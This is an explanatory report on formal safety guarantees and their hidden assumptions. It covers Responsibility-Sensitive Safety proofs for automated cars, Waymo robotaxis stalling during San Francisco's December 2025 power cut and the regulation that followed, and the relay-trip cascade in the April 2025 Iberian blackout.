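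This extends from pairs to a whole road only if a car can respond to all its neighbours at once. When the responses only require braking, each sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. With ten neighbours, it does ten separate calculations and takes the lowest result.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a well-meant extra rule could undermine this guarantee. Suppose a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the car in between would have to brake and accelerate at once. An aircraft with one intruder above it and another below can face a similar conflict between climbing and descending, but cars mostly avoid the problem because they can stop.

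Each car must also behave as the others assume it will. In the example, a car responding to danger ahead must brake at 4 m/s² or more to protect itself, but at no more than 8 m/s², because the car behind has allowed only for braking up to that rate. Hasuo describes this as assume-guarantee reasoning. One proof shows that a car is safe if the others act responsibly, and a second must show that the car itself acts responsibly. Hasuo gives only an informal argument for the second, because the five common-sense rules are not exactly defined.

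### Collisions without blame

The theorem about the whole road requires every road user to comply, including pedestrians. If some do not, a complying car still won't run into the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also aim to guarantee that a complying car never causes an accident. This is nearly true by definition, because they assign responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to respond properly.

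The guarantee about blame is valuable to manufacturers because, as Hasuo notes, unclear liability can keep them from deploying automated cars. It is much less valuable to the public, because a passenger in a complying car can still die when a lorry hits it from behind.

The fifth rule requires more than staying blameless. If another driver fails to respond properly, a complying car must swerve or brake to avoid the crash, as long as this doesn't break its obligations to anyone else. However, it plans this manoeuvre assuming the other driver will continue as before, and sometimes no suitable manoeuvre exists.

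Some collisions can also happen without anyone being clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The follower has a car beside it and can't swerve, so it hits the stationary car. To rule this out, the follower would always have to keep its full stopping distance from the leader, which is 45 metres at 30 m/s even if it can brake at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that impractical on a motorway, so they let the follower assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. In the example, the leader broke that rule, although it was not in the collision. They prove that such accidents can't happen if everyone complies, even when some road users can't see each other.

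Similarly, a car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, such as a child, won't rush into the road, so it doesn't have to slow to a crawl beside every parked car. The theorem therefore depends on small children not rushing out. The limits on what a car may assume can vary by location, so a regulator could require more caution near a school, though this would slow traffic.

### What later proofs established

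Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of RSS in KeYmaera X, which also checked the ACAS X proofs. They proved that two cars in one lane never collide if both follow the rule, whether driving in the same direction or towards each other. When one follows the other, the invariant is that if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car would stop behind the front car.

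They also proved that the minimum distances can't be any shorter, because with any smaller gap, some behaviour within the assumptions leads to a collision. Designers who want cars to drive closer together must therefore change a parameter or allow another response, such as swerving.

The model leaves out tyre friction, and Strauss and Mitsch left the proof for sideways movement to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, which keeps the cases for lengthways movement separate, but it can change its sideways direction without stopping.

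The following-distance proof also assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show that the formula can give too short a distance otherwise. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², both at 20 m/s, and the designer enters these true values. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the car would come to rest well behind the lorry's stopping point. But the car takes half a second to react, and gets about 1.9 metres closer to the lorry before it slows to the lorry's speed. If the gap is smaller than that, the car hits the lorry while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover this case.

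Junctions need their own rules and proofs. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, cite a report that a simulated car drove dangerously at a junction despite the protection of an RSS software library. They explain that the library was essentially using the following-distance rule there. Their own proof covers a car turning right across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the left. The car's proper response is to brake as hard as it can. A program derived a condition under which braking is safe by working backwards from the states in which both cars occupy the same part of the junction.

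They then simulated 2,916 starting situations, each with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car. None of the 2,296 situations that met the condition led to a collision. In 558 of the other 620, at least one behaviour led to a collision, so the condition was seldom too cautious. The proof assumes that no other vehicle matters, that both cars stay in their lanes, and that the oncoming driver brakes within the response time after the turning car gets in the way.

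Haydon and colleagues also explicitly separate the RSS theorem, "if all vehicles comply, there is no collision", from the assumption that all vehicles do comply, and they prove only the theorem. They consider the assumption realistic because the rules are simple enough for outsiders to check and regulators to impose. The assumption is plausible for automated cars, but much less so for human drivers.

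*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) deals with the failure of a different assumption, that the other cars keep a constant speed. In its example, a car has to cross several lanes and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. If the assumption holds, the car provably gets there without a collision. If another car changes speed, the car switches to a simpler controller that gives up on the stopping place and only keeps a safe distance from the cars ahead. This still prevents collisions, provided that nobody runs into the car from behind. In an emergency, the car can therefore lose the liveness property and keep the safety property, although it may end up stopped in a traffic lane.

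### Human drivers, bad roads and imperfect sensors

Hasuo considers a world without traffic accidents unrealistic, because some vehicles may not follow the rules, especially those driven by humans. To reduce this problem, *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes giving human-driven cars a version of RSS too, which would intervene gently when the car's distance became unsafe. This would probably prevent many accidents, but the guarantee would still require everyone to comply, and drivers who wanted full control could switch the system off.

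Koopman and colleagues, who include an engineer from Mobileye's parent company Intel, also point out that a car has no precise value for its own b_min, let alone for the other car's b_max. Its brakes may be hot, wet or worn. In a bend, turning uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces braking by about 1 m/s², as much as the wet road did in the example. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than the ones its manufacturer fitted. A single set of worst-case values would have to cover both a dry, flat road and an icy hill, so the car would always drive as if it were on the icy hill, and few people would want to use it.

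Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own parameters and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its category, so the guarantee is worst-case within a category and probabilistic overall. They prefer this to picking a "worst" value that real conditions will sometimes exceed, which they say merely hides the problem.

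Sensor errors can also undermine the proof. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can't be relied on to keep a safe distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated this objection and proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object. They calculated that engineers could then confirm a rate of one fatality per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This part of their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the subsystems failing independently, but heavy snow can impair cameras and laser scanners together while also making the road slippery.

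### Who sets the parameters

Greater caution reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If b_max were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as if it were standing still. In the example, the minimum distance would grow from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. If cars are five metres long, the lane could then carry only about 1,000 cars an hour, instead of about 1,600.

If b_max is too low, the proof fails more often. A sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops from 20 m/s in 20 metres instead of 25, so a follower that kept exactly 40.4 metres away could hit it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). RSS would hold the sports car responsible because it braked harder than b_max, even if its driver was braking to avoid hitting a child. Manufacturers could limit the brakes of all new cars to make the assumption true, but Koopman and colleagues warn that a strict limit would cause other collisions by lengthening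 stopping distances.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the parameters of RSS, because the parameters determine what road users may expect of each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly defends the flexibility of RSS because it lets each society choose its own balance between safety and usefulness. A proof can't settle that choice, which is partly political.

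Some researchers find the usual RSS distances too cautious for their purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, replaces them with the distances that would be enough if cars reacted instantly and braked as hard as physically possible. A driver who breaks the RSS limit may therefore still have a good chance of avoiding a crash.

RSS also doesn't guarantee that traffic keeps moving. Its designers tried to avoid excessive caution. For example, they rejected a rule that cars may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. But a car that stands still satisfies the following-distance rule, even if it blocks the street as the driverless taxis did in San Francisco. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the same formula to air taxis and also notes that it assures safety but not traffic flow.

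### Standards as of 2026

The main standard in this area is IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by IEEE, an international engineering association. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated cars. It does not require RSS, and IEEE has described how several formal models can use the same assumptions.

IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report 5 May 2026* (2026) lists two additions. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, covers more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, advises developers on applying the assumptions, including how to find suitable values for them. IEEE states that following this advice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

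## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights failed along major roads, and police officers directed traffic. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a large fleet on the streets. Some of its cars stopped in front of dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of the junction, and human drivers had to swerve around them.

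The accounts of that day describe blocked streets, not collisions, and the no-collision theorem for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not rule out blocked streets.

### A car that asks before it crosses

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. When heavy traffic makes it hard to tell whose turn it is, the car may send a "confirmation check" to Waymo's remote staff. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, call these staff remote assistants. They can give a car information, advice or a new goal, but they do not steer or brake.

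Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked well enough in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they requested so many checks at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to make the congestion worse. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A second article in Fortune (2025) reports that the service resumed on Sunday evening.

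City supervisors held a hearing about the power cut on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had knocked out the traffic lights.

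### How the queue grew

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 50 requests a minute, and the fleet sends 40 a minute on an ordinary day. A short queue may form by chance, but the staff catch up. When the lights fail, the fleet sends 120 a minute, and the backlog grows by 70 every minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 14 minutes. Even if demand then fell straight back to 40 a minute, the backlog would shrink by only 10 a minute and take 70 minutes to clear.

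This version exaggerates the growth, because a car that is already waiting sends no more requests. If the fleet has 1,500 cars and each moving car sends a request every 12.5 minutes on average, the fleet sends 120 requests a minute when every car is moving. Requests become rarer as cars stop, and the queue stops growing when 625 cars are still moving, because they send only the 50 requests a minute that staff can answer. The other 875 cars, more than half the fleet, are stopped in the road, and each waits 17.5 minutes for an answer. If the jams also make requests harder to handle and staff can answer only 25 a minute, nearly 1,190 cars are stopped and the wait rises to more than 47 minutes.

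Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for one car. In assume-guarantee terms, the car is guaranteed to clear the junction quickly if an answer comes quickly. That depends on what the other 1,499 cars are doing, just as the number of free places in the flood shelter depended on the other dispatchers. Testing one car at one dark signal won't reveal the problem, and neither will a staffing estimate based on ordinary days, when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. A power cut is a common cause of failure for the whole fleet because all the cars need help in the same hour.

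The cars also share the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith was struck by how some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose six cars stand in a line, and the five at the back send requests for help before the one at the front. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival will handle five cars that cannot move before they reach the one blocking them. In *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), by the public broadcaster KQED, the president of the local firefighters' union, Sam Gebler, describes the same pattern. He says that "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do.

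Lost connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Remote staff cannot help a car that has no connection, however many of them are on duty. In its statement, Waymo attributed the delays to the spike in requests and did not mention lost connections. Smith also speculates that the staff did answer but the cars' software rejected every suggestion, which Waymo has not confirmed.

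After the outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, if cars asked a third as often, they would send 40 requests a minute even with the whole fleet moving, which the staff could handle. However, cars will cross some junctions without a check that Waymo once considered prudent. This may be a good trade, especially if the staff nearly always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway, but Waymo has not published figures on how often they did. The company also told the supervisors that it had set up a form of triage for urgent problems. Triage doesn't increase the number of requests staff can handle, but it can let them help the car at the front of the line first.

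Limiting the area to 625 cars would keep requests to an average of at most 50 a minute, which the staff can handle. Like the quotas for the shelter, the limit requires no messages between cars during the emergency. But if all 625 cars request help at the moment the lights go out, the last one still waits 12.5 minutes. The limit also depends on an estimate of how often each car will request help, which could be wrong in a new kind of emergency.

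### Keeping emergency routes passable

What mattered most to the public on 20 December was that ambulances and fire engines could get through. Suppose the city designates a set R of emergency routes. A possible specification is:

For every route r in R and every time t, if an emergency vehicle needs r at time t, then r has a continuous free lane at least 3.5 metres wide from t + 60 seconds until the vehicle has passed.

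The 60 seconds and the 3.5 metres are only examples, and a real city would have to choose its own values. The deadline makes this a safety property.

The no-collision specification requires d_ij(t) > 0 for every pair of road users i and j at every time t, where d_ij(t) is the distance between them. Suppose that all the cars in a fleet stop a metre apart across every lane of an emergency route, and everyone else stops behind them. None of the distances changes, so there is never a collision, but an ambulance can't get through. A proof that road users never collide therefore can't establish that emergency routes stay clear. Nor would a proof that the routes stay clear rule out collisions, because two cars could still scrape each other in a side street.

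Adding a requirement that every taxi eventually reach its destination would not help much, because a taxi that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes before driving on could still meet it.

No taxi company could guarantee the route specification by itself, because human drivers, buses and fallen trees can also block a road. A company can commit to part of it, for example that none of its cars will stand in the emergency lane for more than 60 seconds after an official has asked for the lane. To prove that, its engineers would have to assume that a stopped car can move out of the way on its own or will get help within the 60 seconds, and that it has somewhere to go. Both assumptions are doubtful in a traffic jam after a power cut.

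Engineers can make the first of these assumptions easier to meet. For example, a car could enter a junction only after it has resolved any uncertainty about crossing and can see free space on the far side. A car that needs help would then wait before the junction, or at the kerb if it can reach it, even if every connection is down. Waiting cars could still block the lanes leading to the junction, and a pedestrian or another driver could still force a car to stop halfway across.

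When an automated car cannot or should not continue its trip, it can go into a "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in the middle of a junction could arguably meet this definition. However, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a car whose driving system fails can stop safely, including, "to the extent practicable", how it gets out of the traffic lanes. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's own definition should set a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs with systems that still need a person ready to take over.

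### Waymo and its critics

Waymo argues that the scale of the outage was the main cause of the gridlock and that its cars handled most dark signals as intended. It also cites more than 100 million miles driven without a human driver and a record of improving road safety. If its cars do prevent crashes on ordinary days, the disruption that Saturday has to be weighed against the injuries they avoid throughout the year. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, welcomes the technology as long as companies deploy it in a way that supports emergency work.

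The figure of 7,000 signals is hard to interpret without knowing how many crossings failed. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the 1,500 stalled cars, because some may have stalled several times and others only got stuck behind them. If each had failed once at a dark signal, the cars would have failed in more than one attempt out of six. Even a low rate could matter a great deal. If one crossing in a hundred had failed, about 70 blockages would have resulted, and the harm would have depended on where they were and how long they lasted. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

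City officials complained that Waymo answered emergency services too slowly, in one case taking almost an hour. They also objected that firefighters and police officers had to move its cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much for this. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidizing the development and operation of automated vehicles.

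### California's rules for fleets in emergencies

The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and its requirements for emergencies took effect on 1 July, together with a state law on the same subject. The law, which FindLaw reproduces as section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, requires companies to:

- answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds
- give emergency workers next to a car a way to talk to a remote operator, also within 30 seconds
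- ensure that the operator can immobilize the car, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it
- direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an "emergency geofencing message", in which an official marks the area as off limits.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a company can meet it even if its cars are stuck in a jam and cannot obey. A marked-up draft from California DMV (2025) shows that the regulation originally defined the marked area as one where automated vehicles may not operate. The final version defines it as an area that the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid, which matches the law. This obligation is more reasonable for the company, which can control what it sends but not whether the road is free, though it gives the public weaker protection. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle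 Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) nevertheless states that cars inside the area must exit and that a company may lose its permit for violations.

The 30-second limits cover calls from officials, not requests from the cars, and the regulations set no maximum load for them. During the blackout, the surge of requests from cars also delayed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, so a company that wants to answer every call within 30 seconds has to decide how bad an emergency to staff for. The regulations do address lost communication by requiring companies to certify that they use a redundant network to monitor their cars and to describe what a car does if the link fails.

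Before approving a fleet, the DMV must be satisfied that it poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" could cover a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. Officials still decide this by judging the evidence, and nobody has to prove that the roads will stay passable.

### The Fourth of July 2026

Three days after the emergency rules took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks. *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), a report by the radio station ALT 98.7, attributes the congestion to the crowds and to unplanned road closures. Several Waymo cars ran out of charge in the jam, and tow trucks had to remove them. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED.

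There was no power cut this time, but the cars depended on another shared resource, the road back to their chargers, and a jam can keep many cars from charging at once. Waymo's update for dark traffic lights could not have helped with that. The city's transit agency also had failures that night, for which it apologised.

On 16 July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for statewide standards, arguing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." The city has little authority over driverless cars, which two state agencies regulate. Lurie has generally supported Waymo. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he asked for a manual override that works, more transparency before and after major events, and proof that the cars can cope with large-scale incidents.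 He cited reports that the override had failed on 4 July when public safety workers tried to use it.

According to the letter, the rules also have a gap for planned events. California defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which doesn't cover a fireworks show that the city announced in advance. The unplanned road closures might have qualified, but the cars were already among the crowds by then.

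The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, wrote to developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency called this a "functional insufficiency", so it did not regard the incidents as rare exceptions.

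On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would direct NHTSA to set minimum national standards for emergencies. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) describes it as largely a copy of California's rules, with a 24-hour hotline and a two-minute limit for geofence requests. These measures would help officials reach a company and move its cars. They would not by themselves stop 1,500 cars from sending help requests at once, although NHTSA's new standards might.

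### Withdrawing the fleet before a storm

California's regulations also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant to the no-collision specification, but the DMV was concerned about cars repeatedly entering places where people were working on the road.

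A week later, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before it suspended its robotaxi service at about 11 am, according to the Machine Record's incident register entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere. With more storms and unusually high tides expected, Waymo agreed to suspend service earlier the next time. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that the next suspension began at 4 am on Monday 23 November, with no end date.

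Waymo can withdraw its fleet when the assumptions behind a guarantee are about to fail. If its engineers have no good evidence about how the cars behave in deep water, the cars can stay in the depot until the water drains. A parked fleet sends no requests to the remote staff and blocks no ambulances, so it meets its share of both specifications. The company only needs to recognise that conditions will be outside the range for which it has evidence, without predicting exactly how the cars would fail.

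The timing of a withdrawal makes a large difference. On 18 November, a smaller fleet than usual was still on the road when the water rose, whereas on 23 November the pause began before the forecast rain. A company that waits until its cars are in trouble has to bring them back along roads the emergency has blocked, and on 20 December Waymo had to do this in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Nobody can forecast a substation fire or an earthquake in the same way, so the fleet would still be on the streets when one happened. Advance withdrawal is therefore useful for storms and fireworks, but the cars still need a way to clear the road from wherever they are, possibly without contact with staff.

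Withdrawing the taxis also deprives the public of transport, often when people need it most. Smith told ABC7 that keeping the cars away from major events might work for a while but not permanently, because a night-time janitor still has to get home and an emergency room technician to the hospital. While a city has few driverless taxis, these people can find another way to travel. If many households gave up their own cars and relied on the taxis, pausing the service before a flood could leave them without a way out, and those who found other drivers would put more cars on the road. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have therefore called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

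With a partial withdrawal, the company in the invented example could run 625 cars during a storm, instead of 1,500 or none, and give priority to hospital staff and people leaving flooded districts. It would have to know in advance how many requests wet streets produce and whether its cars can recognise water too deep to cross.

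## Power plants and protection devices: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

When Waymo parks its cars before a storm, the roads get emptier for everyone else. Power plants also disconnect automatically when conditions become dangerous for them, often within a fraction of a second, but a plant that leaves the grid can make conditions worse for the plants that stay. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a cascade of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

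ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first time that rising voltage and power plants disconnecting had combined in this way to black out part of the continental European grid.

### Voltage and reactive power

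Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main long-distance lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage rises too high, it can destroy insulation and electronics.

In an alternating-current grid, active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work, such as turning a motor. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), flows back and forth between the equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it. It does no work, but it largely determines the voltage. If an area produces more reactive power than it absorbs, the voltage there rises.

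A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar at any load and absorbs 60 Mvar when it carries 500 MW. The amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so at 250 MW it absorbs only 15 Mvar, and the surplus 45 Mvar raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines are therefore a common cause of high voltage.

Spain had several ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. Its rules required conventional plants, such as gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric ones, to absorb more when the voltage rose. Operators could also switch on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 1 Mvar for every 5 MW absorbs 100 Mvar at 500 MW but only 50 Mvar at 250 MW, even if the voltage is already too high.

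A protection relay measures the voltage at one point and disconnects the equipment if the voltage stays above a set limit for longer than a set delay. Engineers then say the plant has tripped. The relay is a simple agent, with one measurement and one action, and its purpose is to protect the equipment it disconnects.

### From oscillations to collapse

It was a sunny spring day, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage began to vary more at about 9:00. Shortly after 10:30, it briefly approached Spain's upper limit of 435 kV in part of the network.

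From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated about 0.6 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal. A slower oscillation of about 0.2 times a second followed from 12:19 to 12:22, as distant parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol to reduce Spain's exports, connect more lines inside Spain, and set a direct-current link to France to carry constant power. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, partly because the lines carried less power.

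The oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage, so the operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, adds that the company asked for another gas plant in the south to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start.

At 12:32:00, the voltage was below 420 kV and the oscillations had died down. The table below combines times and amounts from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a slide presentation of the panel's findings, with details from Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems.

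| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and net demand in local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, disconnecting 928 MW. |
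| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

A relay tripped the Granada transformer because the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side was too high. The voltage on the 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV at the time. According to Red Eléctrica, the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and the voltage on the 400 kV side rose to 424 kV after they disconnected.

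Nineteen seconds later, the Badajoz plants tripped. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the last control-room readings at one of the substations as 429.9 to 434.0 kV. A faster instrument recorded 435.4 kV at the time of the trip, but the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading. The voltage then rose above 435 kV as more plants disconnected.

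WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some plants tripped because their owners had no fault recordings. The exact order of many events is also unclear because they happened so close together.

### Why each trip caused another

A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power. It also stops supplying active power, which in southern Spain left the lines that had carried it more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants.

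An invented example shows when this turns into a cascade. Five plants have relays set to trip at 436, 441, 446, 451 and 456 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 6 kV. All five are connected at 435 kV. If the voltage rises by 1 kV, the first plant trips and the voltage reaches 442 kV. This trips the second plant, and so on until all five have disconnected and the voltage is 466 kV. If each trip raised the voltage by only 4 kV, the first trip would take it to 440 kV and the cascade would stop there. The cascade therefore continues only if each trip raises the voltage to at least the next relay's limit.

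In the example, every relay correctly protects its own plant, but this was only partly true in Spain. Red Eléctrica considers the Granada trip incorrect because the rules apply to the voltage where the plant connects to the transmission grid, and that voltage was within limits. The relay was measuring at a different point, where the voltage was too high for its setting, so it could work as its owner had configured it and still break the grid's rules. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements.

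Even if everyone had followed the rules, there would have been little room for error. According to Power Magazine, Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted grid voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which plants could disconnect.

*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*, a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows why the overvoltage did not count as a violation under ENTSO-E's incident classification scale either.

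According to the post (2026), the voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds. A specification with that threshold can miss a collapse that takes less than 30 seconds.

### What load shedding did

Losing power plants also lowers the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) and falls when consumption exceeds generation. Automatic load shedding restores the balance by disconnecting consumers in stages. Red Eléctrica reports that about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants disconnected at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. Industrial customers and local networks began disconnecting at 49 Hz.

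The panel found that load shedding worked as designed in both countries. But the grid had too much voltage at the same time as it was short of power, and load shedding, the standard remedy for the shortage, made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting consumers takes more load off the lines, which raises the voltage and can trip more plants. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute, explains that disconnecting either consumers or power plants tends to worsen an overvoltage.

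The direct-current link had a similar problem. Operators had set it to constant power to damp the oscillations, so it kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power.

### The N-1 criterion

Grid operators plan for failures using the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed that the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and in its longer report the company counts failures up to N-12.

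That count deserves some caution, because Red Eléctrica has an interest in showing that the event exceeded what it had to plan for. The list includes conventional plants that did not absorb enough reactive power, which was a continuing condition rather than a sudden failure. It also counts trips separately even though earlier trips helped cause later ones.

N-1 is a worst-case guarantee about single failures, and operators can check it with one calculation per element. A grid with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 calculations. Checking every pair would take 499,500, and checking every group of three would take more than 166 million. Operators can reasonably skip these combinations if failures are rare and independent. But a high voltage that reaches many relays at once can trip them all, just as bad fuel in a shared tank could stop both of a hospital's generators.

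The calculations also depend on how the surviving plants respond. Red Eléctrica says it always assumed that all plants met their obligations. In assume-guarantee terms, it relied on the plants' guarantees without confirming that the plants would keep them. The Granada trip looks harmless by the N-1 standard, since the voltage afterwards was 424 kV, well within the Spanish limit. But the voltage kept rising, and the next plants tripped before operators could do much about it.

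In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026), Luis Rouco, a professor at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, cites a rule that the Spanish system must withstand the loss of 3,000 MW of generation after a short circuit. He and his colleagues simulated the grid as it was at 12:30 and gradually disconnected renewable plants in the south-west. They estimated that the grid could lose only 1,268 MW before the voltage at Carmona, near Seville, rose uncontrollably. By their figures, the trips at Granada and Badajoz removed 1,085 MW, and a further trip near Seville brought the total to 1,635 MW.

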